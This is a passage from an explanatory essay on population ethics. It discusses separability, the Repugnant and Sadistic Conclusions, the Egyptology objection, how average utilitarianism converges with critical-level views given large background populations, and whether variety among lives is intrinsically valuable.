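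| View | Value of 10 billion lives at 100 | Value of m lives at 1 | Number of lives at 1 needed to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | m | More than 1 trillion |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | 100 billion | m | More than 100 billion |
| Critical-level, with c = 10 | 900 billion | −9m | No number is enough |
| Average | 100 | 1 | No number is enough |
| Rank-weighted, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Just under 100 | Less than 1 | No number is enough |
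| Variable-value, with a ceiling of 3 | 300 | At most 3 | No number is enough |

Priority for the worse off makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach. Taking the square root of each person's welfare reduces the value of an excellent life from 100 to 10 but leaves a life at 1 unchanged, so a tenth as many of the poorer lives are enough to match the excellent one.

A non-separable view avoids the conclusion only if it limits how much value extra lives can add. Suppose the multiplier in a variable-value view were √n, which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. The 10 billion excellent lives would then be worth 10 million, and just over 100 trillion lives at 1 would be worth more. Similarly, if rank weights fall towards a positive number instead of zero, each extra life at 1 adds at least that number, and enough such lives outweigh any fixed population.

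Greaves describes another way to limit how much population size counts, which the philosopher Theodore Sider devised as a counterexample, not a serious proposal. Sider's view ranks people with positive welfare from best to worst off and gives the best off the most weight. Adding a life worth living never makes things worse, and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. But with weights of 1 and 1/2, two people at 100 and 20 score 110, while two people at 60 score 90. On this view, equalising their welfare would therefore make the world worse even though the total stays the same, which almost nobody believes.

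Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by counting lives at welfare level 1 as making the world worse, but it still implies a weaker version. If the critical level, c, is 10, more than 900 billion lives at 11 are better than 10 billion at 100. Raising c until a life just above it is clearly good would make this easier to accept, but *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls a high critical level a double-edged sword.

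A positive critical level c also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that it is sometimes better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. With c = 10, adding one person at −20 changes the world's value by −30, while adding seven people at 5 changes it by −35, so adding the person at −20 is better. Average utilitarianism can give the same verdict. If ten people live at 100, adding the seven people at 5 lowers the average far more than adding the one at −20.

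Blackorby and colleagues report a proof that, given their standard axioms, a separable function can avoid both of these conclusions only if it sometimes favors adding a life that is not worth living. They also construct a non-separable function that avoids both. It sorts populations into three bands by average welfare and ranks every population in a higher band above every population in a lower one. Within each band, it ranks populations by critical-level utilitarianism if their average welfare is above c, by average utilitarianism if it is between zero and c, and by total utilitarianism if it is zero or lower.

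Blackorby and colleagues still prefer to keep separability and accept the Sadistic Conclusion. They point out that if any available option has an average above c, the simple rule and the banded rule rank the same option best. This makes the Sadistic Conclusion less troubling in practice, though it doesn't make the comparison itself any more plausible.

Defenders of total utilitarianism question whether we should reject the Repugnant Conclusion. The online introduction *Population Ethics* lists several of their replies, including that people have a poor grasp of very large numbers and may picture lives barely worth living as bad lives. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism. If these replies succeed, they remove the main reason for a positive critical level, but they do not weaken the case for rank weights, which concerns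 equality.

### What separability leaves

Someone might hope to find a quite different separable function that has none of these problems. A theorem that Blackorby and colleagues prove in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* largely rules this out. It concerns functions that rank every pair of populations and take only welfare into account. Three of its five axioms are Pareto, Anonymity and separability. The other two are:

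- **Continuity:** for a fixed population, small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- **Existence of a critical level:** for at least one population, there is some welfare level at which an extra person would make things neither better nor worse.

The only functions that satisfy all five are the critical-level ones, in a general form that allows priority for the worse off:

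V = [f(w₁) − f(c)] + [f(w₂) − f(c)] + … + [f(wₙ) − f(c)].

Total utilitarianism is the case where f(w) = w and c = 0, and ordinary prioritarianism is the case where c = 0.

The first of the proof's three main steps covers populations of the same size, with at least three members. If we can compare outcomes for any group without looking at the rest of the population, a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman implies that the score is a sum with one term for each person. Anonymity then makes the function f in each term the same for everyone.

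Second, every population must have the same critical level. Suppose c is the critical level for some population P, so that P with an extra person at c is exactly as good as P. By separability, the two sides remain equally good if we add any other population Q to both and then remove P from both. So Q with an extra person at c is exactly as good as Q.

The last step is to compare populations of different sizes, say one of five people and one of three. We can add two people at c to the smaller population without changing its value, and then compare the two populations of five by summing f(w). Summing f(w) − f(c) over the original members of each population gives the same ranking without adding anyone.

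Average utilitarianism and the Gini-based family satisfy the other four axioms, so only separability rules them out, and their defenders must reject it. The theorem doesn't show that they would be wrong to do so, though there are serious objections to letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on people who are unaffected by the choice between them.

A weaker form of separability lets the number of unaffected people matter but not their welfare, so the critical level may change with population size. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with a critical level of zero for populations of up to three and nine for larger ones. With these levels, in Parfit's example with Euclid, having the second child is better whatever Euclid's welfare was. If Euclid turns out to have had an equally well-off twin, helping the first child becomes better, because the second child would be the fifth person instead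 of the fourth.

We can also reach critical-level views from an axiom that looks much weaker than separability. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, assume only that we can ignore the welfare of the dead. In a later survey, they explain why this assumption is stronger than it seems. If everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, Pareto makes the outcomes equally good even if people's dates of birth differ. So we can imagine that any unaffected group lived and died long ago, and by the axiom we can then ignore them too. To ignore the dead but not distant strangers, we would have to let the timing of lives affect how good an outcome is.

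Another way out is to give up completeness, the assumption that any two populations can be ranked. *Population Ethics* describes critical-range views, which replace the single threshold with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. If the range runs from zero to the point where lives are clearly worthwhile, these views avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. However, they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by leaving the vast population of barely worthwhile lives unranked against the excellent one, and most people who reject that conclusion think the excellent population is better.

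### Same numbers, different lives

All these functions, separable or not, depend only on a list of welfare numbers, so they must give a million copies of one life with welfare 100 the same score as a million different lives with welfare 100.

Economists have an argument for this restriction. Blackorby and colleagues derive it from three assumptions about how a ranking should respond to welfare:

- The ranking must work for every possible assignment of welfare to people.
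- The comparison between two outcomes must depend on welfare in those two outcomes and not in any third.
- If everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, the outcomes must be equally good, which economists call Pareto indifference.

Together these imply that only welfare can affect the ranking. Someone who values variety in itself will probably want to reject Pareto indifference. Suppose the same million people would each have welfare 100 whether they all became painters or took up a thousand different occupations. Pareto indifference implies that the two outcomes are equally good.

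Blackorby and colleagues find the principle attractive because they use a broad notion of welfare that includes health, freedom, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. This is a good reply to anyone who values variety for its effects on people, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the pattern matters as well.

Someone can use only welfare numbers without believing that nothing else matters. Greaves notes that the literature usually holds other values fixed, such as whether people get what they deserve, to study welfare on its own. This simplification is reasonable for many choices, but it fails when the options differ in the feature we are holding fixed. In a choice between a monoculture and a varied population, for example, the difference in kinds of life is the main thing we want to evaluate.

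Under variable-value views, extra lives add less value as the population grows, but the multiplier g(n) depends only on the number of people. It reduces the value of another life by the same amount whether that life is unlike any before it or an exact copy of an existing one. To treat the two differently, a function would also need information about how similar the lives are.

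## What is lost if unaffected people can change the ranking?

Under average utilitarianism, anyone who has ever lived can change how our options rank, even if our choice doesn't affect them. Critics object that most of these people are irrelevant, and that counting them can imply that adding a miserable life is better than adding several good ones. But if there are enough unaffected people, many non-separable views rank our options almost exactly as additive views do.

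### Must we study ancient Egypt?

Suppose a couple could have a child who would live well without changing anyone else's welfare. According to average utilitarianism, the child improves the world only if her welfare is above the average for everyone else who ever lives. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, objected that the couple's decision would then depend partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Parfit later used the ancient Egyptians as the example, so philosophers now call this the Egyptology objection.

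In McMahan's example, counting past people reverses a ranking by average welfare. We can add either 100,000 people at welfare 5 or 1,000 people at welfare 50. If we count only the 10,000 existing people, all at welfare 1, adding the smaller group gives the higher average, 5.45 against 4.64. If we also count a million people from the recent past, again at welfare 1, adding the larger group gives the higher average, 1.36 against 1.05.

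Distance in space raises the same problem. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, consider aliens in galaxies too remote for us to exchange messages with them within a human lifetime. They find it just as implausible that these aliens should matter when deciding whether to have a child.

The weaker part of the objection is that we can't find out how well such distant lives go. Many theories also depend on facts that nobody can obtain, and an average utilitarian could settle for approximately right answers. The stronger part is that these facts would seem irrelevant even if we had them. A complete record of welfare in ancient Egypt would not seem to give anyone a reason for or against having a child today.

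### Limiting who counts

A holist can reply that only some unaffected people matter to the ranking, and Tarsney and colleagues agree that this is sometimes plausible. Suppose we object to inequality only between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. This view is non-separable, but it doesn't seem absurd to ask how a child would fare compared with the rest of her community.

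Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year, and then adding up the averages. The ancient Egyptians then have no effect on whether a child born today raises or lowers her period's average. Grill finds it implausible that an existing person's welfare should matter less because there are more people, but he is less troubled by this for future people. He thinks a benefit to one person born in 2207 could be worth half as much if the population that year turns out to be twice as large as we expected.

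Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at the same time doesn't make two people relevant to each other. An ancient Mesoamerican had no more contact with the Egyptians of her day than we have. And if animals count, parents might have a reason to avoid a year when cicadas hatch, so that their well-off child has a larger effect on a smaller group's average. They also give an example with three people:

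| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
| Second person | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Third person | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Sum of the averages | 26 + 11 = 37 | 30 + 15 = 45 |

Everyone is worse off in outcome B, yet Grill's view ranks it higher. The second person's welfare is below the average for period 1 and above the average for period 2, so delaying her birth raises both averages. This seems a worse problem than the Egyptology objection, since average utilitarianism never ranks an outcome higher when the same people all fare worse in it.

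Another option is to count only people in our causal future, meaning those our actions could still affect. This excludes the Egyptians and the most distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who follow this rule and want the highest average can work against each other. Anna chooses first. She can create either one person at 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

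If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at 6. If she creates the person at −1, he has to count that person, so he creates the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.5, whereas the one at 6 would give 2.5. Anna counts everyone, so she creates the person at −1, because she prefers an average of 3.5 to the average of 3 from people at 0 and 6. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, since that gives an average of 3.75 for Anna and 5 for Ben.

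MacAskill makes a bolder reply in *The Saturation View: some responses*. He argues that what has already happened in a life can affect the value of what happens next, and that other people's lives can affect the value of ours in the same way if we think of all beings as parts of one collective person. This requires us to believe that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. Even then, memories and plans connect the days of a single life, and nothing similar connects a child born today with a farmer on the ancient Nile. The Saturation View can answer the original objection without assuming this much, because it implies that only lives or experiences similar to ours affect how much value ours add, as Forethought explains.

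### Adding miserable lives

The Sadistic Conclusion gets its name from *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000). Suppose 100 people have welfare 80. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 79.1, while adding ten people at 60 lowers it to 78.2. Average utilitarianism therefore implies that adding the one life not worth living is better than adding the ten good ones, although neither addition affects the original 100 people.

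Variable-value views have the same problem. Arrhenius considers a version of Ng's view on which each extra person adds 90% as much to the multiplier as the one before. If the population starts with one person at welfare 100, adding someone at −1 gives a score of about 94, while adding two people at 1 gives about 92. Ng accepted that, on his view, adding good lives could sometimes make things worse. He suggested a multiplier that levels off slowly, so that this happens only when the new lives are much worse than the existing ones or the population is already very large. But Arrhenius points out that in large enough populations, adding many excellent lives can still be worse than adding a few terrible ones.

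Average utilitarianism also gives strange results when most lives are bad. Parfit imagined a world where tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. If people had children who would suffer slightly less than their parents, the average would rise, so the view implies that having these children would improve the world.

Holists can answer that additive views must accept either the Sadistic or the Repugnant Conclusion, depending on their critical level. With a positive critical level, additive views imply a stronger version of the Sadistic Conclusion: for any population in which everyone has negative welfare, some population in which everyone has positive welfare is worse. Arrhenius proves that if a theory is based only on welfare and meets three reasonable conditions, it has at least one of three counterintuitive implications, two of which are the Sadistic and Repugnant Conclusions.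 The Sadistic Conclusion is therefore a serious problem for average utilitarianism but a poor reason to insist on separability.

Another response is to accept the Sadistic Conclusion. A comment on *Embracing the Sadistic Conclusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that total utilitarians who also think art is good in itself are already committed to it. For example, an unhappy painter at −1 whose work is worth 10 would add 9 to the world, while a contented person at 1 who creates nothing would add only 1. However, the painter's misery comes with something valuable, whereas the person at −10 in the first example contributes only a smaller fall in the average. Grill concedes that summing averages does not avoid the objection either.

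### When averages behave like sums

Tarsney and Thomas show that average utilitarianism becomes more like an additive view as the background population grows. Suppose everyone in the background population has welfare 50, option X adds 10 people at welfare 60, and option Y adds 100 people at 52. The table gives the average welfare under each option for background populations of different sizes.

| Size of background | Average with X | Average with Y |
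|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 |
| 10 | 55 | 51.8 |
| 80 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| 1,000 | 50.10 | 50.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0001 | 50.0002 |

X is better when there are fewer than 80 other people, the options tie at 80, and Y is better when there are more. With a million other people, both options barely raise the average, but Y raises it twice as much as X.

To see why, suppose we add n people with average welfare w̄ to N people with average welfare c. The average rises by

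n × (w̄ − c) / (n + N).

The numerator is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives the new people when the critical level is c. Here it is 10 × 10 = 100 for X and 100 × 2 = 200 for Y. The denominators are nearly equal, at 1,000,010 for X and 1,000,100 for Y, so dividing by them barely changes the comparison. The larger the background, the more closely average utilitarianism matches a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare.

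Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how large the background has to be. Write V for an option's critical-level score and n for the number of people it adds. If the critical-level view prefers Y, average utilitarianism is certain to agree once

N > [n(Y) × V(X) − n(X) × V(Y)] / [V(Y) − V(X)].

In this case the right-hand side is (100 × 100 − 10 × 200) / 100 = 80, which matches the tie in the table. The same formula explains McMahan's example, where the ranking reverses at about 12,800 people. He counted 10,000 people besides the new ones in his first calculation and 1,010,000 in his second.

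Average utilitarianism converges with the critical-level view on both which of two options is better and how much better it is. Convergence on how much better matters when we are uncertain what our actions will do, because we then have to weigh the size of each possible gain by its probability.

Variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view, because their multiplier eventually stops growing and only changes in the average then affect the value. But we can't calculate in general how large the background population must be, since the multiplier might rise almost in proportion to population size up to any size before it levels off.

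Egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarian ones instead. Take the view, mentioned earlier, that reduces total welfare by a fraction of the average gap between people times their number, and set the fraction at 1/4. Suppose the background is huge and everyone in it is at 50. Adding someone at welfare w then changes the value of the world by almost exactly

f(w) = w − ½ × |w − 50|,

where |w − 50| is the distance between w and 50. Raising a new person from 20 to 21 adds 1.5, because it increases total welfare and reduces inequality. Raising her from 80 to 81 adds only 0.5, because it increases both. New people hardly affect the gaps between one another, compared with their gaps from the enormous background, so we can score each of them separately and add the results. This is a prioritarian view that gives extra weight to people below 50.

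### Views that do not converge

These theorems apply to finite populations and to views on which only the number of people at each welfare level matters. For average and variable-value views, the background population's average welfare must stay fixed as the population grows. For egalitarian views, the proportion of the background population at each welfare level must stay fixed, and the measure of inequality must depend smoothly on those proportions. How large the background population must be depends on the options being compared, so no single background population guarantees agreement about every choice.

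Rank-weighted views converge on different views depending on their weights. If the weights fall towards a positive number, the view converges on total utilitarianism, provided that nobody we might add is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it converges on an extreme view that gives absolute priority to the worse off. This extreme view is separable, but we cannot express it as an ordinary sum.

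The effect appears with only ten people at welfare 100. With these weights, adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and another at 1,000. After we add the two at 99, adding a third person at 99.9 makes the world worse. A related implication, which Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion, is that adding one excellent life can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. These views avoid convergence, but such implications count heavily against them.

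Views on which variety matters also fall outside the theorems, because they depend on more than welfare levels.

### How many lives are in the background?

Fewer than 10 billion people are alive today, and about 100 billion have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background is far larger because it includes animals. They assume at least 10¹¹ wild mammals at any one time and a death rate of only 10% a year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, this gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

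The total remains large even if a mouse counts for less than a person. Counting each mammal as a fiftieth of a person still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ people. If we weight animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using the mouse as the typical mammal, the total falls to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

If we cared only about the causal future, we would exclude all these past animals. But most choices hardly affect how many wild animals will have each level of welfare over the next century, even if they change which animals are born. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that these future animals alone would form a background population of at least 10¹² mammals.

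A background much larger than the present generation can still be small compared with the future. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each living for a century, 10¹⁷ people will live over the next billion years. A civilisation that settled space could be far larger. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe is at least 100 times the size of the part we could ever reach, so if life is common, nearly all life is background. They are much less confident in this argument than in their estimates for Earth.

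They test how much these numbers matter with a choice between present welfare and a lower risk of existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the number of future people. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ people now with average welfare 1, and there will be 10¹⁷ future people with average welfare 2 if we avoid catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, and the background has average welfare 0. The table gives their results, converted into the share of present welfare worth giving up to reduce that chance by one in a billion.

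| Size of background | Average utilitarianism | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000002% | 2% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% | 2% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 2% |

With the most cautious estimate of the background population, 10¹³, average utilitarianism gives catastrophe 2,000 times as much importance as it would with no background. That is still only 1/5,000 of the importance the critical-level view gives it. The two views agree closely only when the background population is also much larger than the future population. Past vertebrates would be numerous enough for the future on Earth assumed here, but not for a civilisation that spread across the galaxies.

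### Which additive view?

Even when a non-separable view behaves like an additive one, we need to know the background to tell which additive view it resembles. With a million people at 50, option Y was better than option X. If those people are at 51.5 instead, the critical-level scores are 85 for X and 50 for Y, so X is better. If they are at 55, the scores are 50 for X and −300 for Y, so adding the people in Y makes the world worse. Total utilitarianism favors Y in all three cases.

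Tarsney and Thomas suggest that small animals might dominate the background population. Most small animals die young, so average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. Average utilitarianism would then give nearly the same advice as total utilitarianism. If the background is large enough and its average welfare is exactly zero, adding slightly more than a trillion lives at welfare 1 is better, on this view, than adding 10 billion at 100. If advanced alien civilisations dominate instead, the average could be very high or very low. If it is high, adding enough people with modestly good lives is worse, on this view, than adding some people whose lives are not worth living. Average utilitarianism can therefore lead to versions of both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions, depending on who else exists.

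The Egyptians would hardly matter. All the humans who have ever lived are a tiny fraction of 10¹⁷ mammals, so an average utilitarian who counts every animal equally would learn more from studying mice than from studying Egyptians. If someone's judgements all concern the same large background, they might rank options just as an additive view would, and it would then be hard to tell from those judgements which view they hold.

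Others could exploit this dependence on the background. Suppose that everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian, everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian, and the two groups can only communicate. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small creatures with welfare close to zero and send us proof. We would then have reason to act almost exactly like total utilitarians, even though creating those creatures made the world worse by our standards if average welfare was positive before. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a weighty objection, because nearly everyone is open to some form of exploitation. But if we held a separable view, the Andromedans would gain nothing by trying this.

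## Is variety good in itself, or only useful?

Whether a new life adds variety depends on which lives already exist, so anyone who values variety for its own sake has to give up separability. That would be unnecessary if varied futures appeal to us only because variety keeps people interested, spreads risk and leads to discoveries, because a theory that adds up welfare can already count those benefits.

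### Angels, stones and colonies

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas observed that even if an angel may be better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone. A related idea, the principle of plenitude, is that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many forms of worthwhile life instead of only the best one. Forethought finds versions of it in Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz.

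*On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) links Aquinas's remark to Hurka's 1983 work on views where each extra life adds less value as the population grows. But on those views, it makes no difference how alike the lives are.

Chappell accounts for similarity with what he calls the diversity principle: "Multiple evaluands count for less the less distinct they are." An evaluand is anything we are evaluating, such as a life. He doesn't say exactly which differences count, but he thinks differences in people's goals and ways of life matter more than differences in hair colour.

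Chappell uses the principle to explain part of our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion. We tend to picture the vast population as the same dull life repeated. If each life instead had modest welfare but contributed something distinctive, he thinks the result would no longer seem so repugnant. He also considers Nietzsche's idea that history repeats itself exactly, forever. If every repetition counted in full, whether this was true would matter enormously, and many of us doubt that it would.

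The principle applies to bad things too. If most hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, their total suffering is less bad than we would expect, which Chappell finds disconcerting. The principle might also imply that torturing a billion people is no worse than torturing one, which seems absurd. Chappell replies that a billion real people would have different memories and thoughts, so their experiences would not be duplicates.

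For a cleaner test, suppose you are a mind that runs as software, and someone is about to make 100 copies of you. Ninety-five will have exactly the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. Would you rather improve the future that the 95 share, or the five different futures? Choosing the five would show a strong commitment to the diversity principle, but Chappell admits that it is hard to have clear intuitions about this case.

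In Livermore's Copied Colonies case (*Valuing Diversity*, 2024), a civilisation sends ships to distant stars, and each ship will be a permanent home for about a million people. The ships carry frozen embryos, and robots raise the first generation. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries genetic copies of the same million embryos. This is much easier, so the civilisation can build more ships and more people live good lives. Under the Unique Plan, there are fewer ships, but each has a different founding population. Livermore assumes that colonies with the same founders would stay extremely similar, and he thinks this gives us some reason to prefer the Unique Plan.

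Copying whole communities avoids a problem with copying one person. A commenter on Forethought's summary of the Saturation View pointed out that if everyone were a copy of the same person, the friends they remembered would not exist. Their relationships would be fake, which on many theories of welfare would make their lives much worse. This objection doesn't apply to the colonists, because their friends are real and differ from one another. But the case for variety may be weaker when whole communities are copied. A reader of MacAskill's replies to critics of Forethought's draft thought that many copies of an improved Earth would not be obviously worse than a more varied universe.

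Livermore cares only about variety in what beings experience, whereas Baum and Owe think variety among lifeless objects can also have value. They imagine the universe is about to end and only the contents of one space capsule will survive. We can fill it with three cups, or with a cup, a ball and a shoe. Baum and Owe prefer the mixed set, even though nobody will ever see it. To check that this isn't just attachment to human civilisation, they replace the household objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", which we know only to be different from each other. They would still prefer one of each, even if a random process made the choice. They conclude with confidence that some diversity is intrinsically valuable, but it's hard to tell whether this preference reflects a judgement about value or a taste for complete sets.

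In another case, Baum and Owe imagine a box that maximises the diversity of whatever we put inside it, with no drawbacks or other effects. They are somewhat drawn to a moderate level of diversity, as in a painting that is neither too plain nor too messy. On balance, they favour using the box, because they suspect that this attraction is aesthetic or comes from the difficulty of grasping anything so complex.

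In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks what we would hope exists on a planet that we will never see or affect. He expects us to prefer life to bare rock, reefs and rainforests to microbes, and inhabitants with different values and projects to inhabitants who all agree. He says that he has not argued for this, only described it vividly in the hope that we already accept it.

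Veit, another philosopher, objects that a preference many of us share doesn't show that diversity has value independently of anyone who values it. This is true, but the same could be said about our preference for pleasure over pain, so the objection gives us no reason to favor a theory that adds up welfare. A more specific problem is that Schwitzgebel's comparisons change several things at once. A planet with rainforests probably has more happiness as well as more variety than a planet of microbes. His comparison between agreement and disagreement comes closer to isolating variety, but life among people who disagree might also be more interesting.

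### Why the copies come out ahead

Pareto and Anonymity rule out preferring the million different lives at 99 to the million copies at 100, and the same argument applies when the varied lives differ in welfare. Suppose a world contains a painter at welfare 98, a mathematician at 99 and a sailor at 100. Pareto implies that raising the painter and the mathematician to 100, while keeping all three people as different as before, would make the world better. Anonymity implies that this improved world is exactly as good as one with three copies of the sailor, so the copies are better than the original varied world. Concern for equality gives no reason to prefer the varied world, because the copies are all equally well off.

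Anyone who still prefers the varied world has to restrict one of the two principles. If the copies would be different people from the painter and the mathematician, restricting Anonymity is enough. We could then rank the improved varied world first, the original varied world second and the copies last. This ranking is consistent with Pareto, which applies only when the same people exist in both worlds.

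But suppose the same three people will exist whatever we do, and we are choosing whether they all live the sailor's life. The painter would gain 2, the mathematician would gain 1 and the sailor would lose nothing. Pareto now implies, without Anonymity, that the copies are better, so a defender of variety has to restrict Pareto as well.

Livermore accepts this. He proposes that making someone better off and no one worse off is an improvement as long as diversity stays the same. On his view, raising the painter and the mathematician to 100 is still an improvement if they stay as different as before, but turning them into copies of the sailor might not be. He points out that if we kept Pareto in full, diversity could only break ties and could never justify even the smallest loss of welfare.

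### One life and many

MacAskill offers several arguments for accepting this drawback. In one, he supposes that you could live for an extraordinarily long time, either repeating the best possible experience throughout without ever getting bored, or having a wide range of wonderful experiences. He expects most of us to choose the range. Some utilitarians have proposed comparing outcomes impartially by imagining living through every life in each one. MacAskill uses this test to argue that if we would want variety within that immensely long life, we should also want it across different people's lives.

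One difficulty is that our preference for variety may depend on memory. A commenter on Forethought's replies said he would choose an amazing experience again over a slightly lesser one if he didn't remember having had it before. Someone living through every life in turn would be in a similar position, since each life contains only its own memories. While living the painter's life, you would not remember having already lived it a million times.

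Another difficulty is that people can have varied lives and still be copies of one another. A commenter on the summary describes a life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art. If variety makes a life better, the best life will be varied, but we could still copy it as often as we liked. Wanting variety within a life explains why we shouldn't fill the future with one repeated moment, but not what would be wrong with repeating a whole life.

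MacAskill can reply that the copied life would still leave out many other lives worth living, such as the life of an artist who gives up everything for painting. But someone who wants a balanced life needn't want to live every unbalanced one too. The argument is most persuasive to people who already think that the boundaries between persons matter little morally.

### First instances

MacAskill also appeals to the special value of doing or making something for the first time. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If repeats of artworks and achievements are worth less and less, the same might be true of lives.

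These examples can be explained without assuming that novelty is good in itself. The first people to reach the South Pole faced dangers and uncertainties that later visitors did not, and Michelangelo had to invent what a copyist only has to reproduce. A commenter on Forethought's post gives an example without these features, in which a polar bear walks a route across the Arctic that no bear has walked before, with no effect on its welfare. The commenter doesn't care that something new has happened, and it is hard to see why anyone should.

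A defender of variety could answer that a new route is too trivial a difference to count. But each copy of a person also has a life that can go well or badly for them, whereas nothing can be good or bad for a replica of *David*. This difference weakens the comparison between lives and statues. The thousandth visitor to see a statue may enjoy it as much as the first did, even though the thousandth replica is worth very little.

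MacAskill suggests that we could also say *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible. This keeps all the value in experiences, but it assumes that new types of experience have extra value, the claim the example was meant to support.

### The sense of loss

MacAskill appeals most directly to a feeling of loss. He asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight so wonderful that we would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. He then supposes that another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the world consists of that moment repeated almost endlessly. The first moment never happens, which MacAskill considers a tremendous loss.

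Many people will share this feeling, but they may have it because novelty is useful. In ordinary life, someone who never tries anything new misses chances to learn and to find something better. The commenter who would repeat the amazing experience points out that describing the feeling vividly doesn't show that it has a different source.

Variety also seems to lose its appeal when the experiences are bad. Suppose we could either repeat one terrible torture forever or alternate it with another that is very slightly worse. Variety gives us no reason to include the second torture, and leaving it out seems clearly better. Baum and Owe consider a capsule that must hold three people in excruciating pain, and they tentatively prefer that all three suffer the same type of pain. MacAskill has a weak intuition that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated.

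A believer in variety can say that only variety among good things is good. Livermore takes this position and holds that suffering is equally bad whether it is common or rare. He responds to the complaint that this asymmetry is arbitrary by saying that we already treat well-being and suffering differently, since we try to increase one and reduce the other. His reply is reasonable, and his position also avoids Chappell's discount for the suffering of similar hens. But it doesn't explain why repetition should make a joy less valuable without making a pain less bad.

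### Boredom, insurance and moral doubt

The main alternative explanation is that variety is good only for its effects. Livermore mentions two such effects in the colony case. Different populations may respond differently to unexpected dangers, so the Unique Plan reduces the risk that every colony fails. And colonists who know that other ships are full of near copies may feel that their own projects matter less. He sets both effects aside by stipulating that the Identical Plan produces more well-being even after allowing for the risk, and that its colonists don't mind having copies.

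Even if we stipulate that nobody is bored or discouraged, we may fail to imagine it. Everyone we have met would eventually tire of repeating a single experience, so when we picture a world of copies we may picture a tedious one. If so, we are counting boredom twice, because the welfare scores already include it. A similar reply can be made to people who prefer a life of varied days, but boredom explains the preference less well when the repeated lives belong to different people. A person living an excellent life for the first time has no reason to find it repetitive, however many others have lived it. Any boredom would have to be our own, as we imagine looking at all the copies together.

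We might also want variety because we are unsure what is valuable. Suppose a civilisation can fill its computers with one design of digital mind, which we think has a 90% chance of being conscious. If it uses only this design, there is a 10% chance that none of the minds will be conscious and the entire future will be worthless. If it divides its computers equally among ten designs with the same odds, and the risks are independent, the chance that none is conscious is one in ten billion. The expected welfare is the same either way, but anyone who wants to avoid a total failure will prefer the ten designs.

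MacAskill accepts that we should sometimes hedge in this way, but he thinks the world of copies is worse even when he sets hedging aside. Once we learned which minds are conscious and which lives are best, we would no longer need variety as a hedge, but we should still want it if it is good in itself. No one has ever been that certain about what is valuable, so it's hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about such a case.

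### Better for no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's summary, thinks it obvious that the world of copies is better. He argues that moving from it to the varied world makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. We could tell the person harmed that the universe is now more varied, but nobody benefits from that variety. He adds that even someone who chose the varied world would not care about its variety once they were living in it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

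We can also consider variety alone, in a case without harm. Suppose two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first gets a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good for whoever has them, so neither being has any reason to prefer one world to the other. Anyone who values variety in itself must think the world with the massage is better, even though it isn't better for anyone.

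MacAskill replies that a preference for variety is a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is better for each person. He adds that insisting strictly on Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond what they do for people. This is a good reply to someone who believes in such values, but it won't persuade a critic who thinks that only welfare matters.

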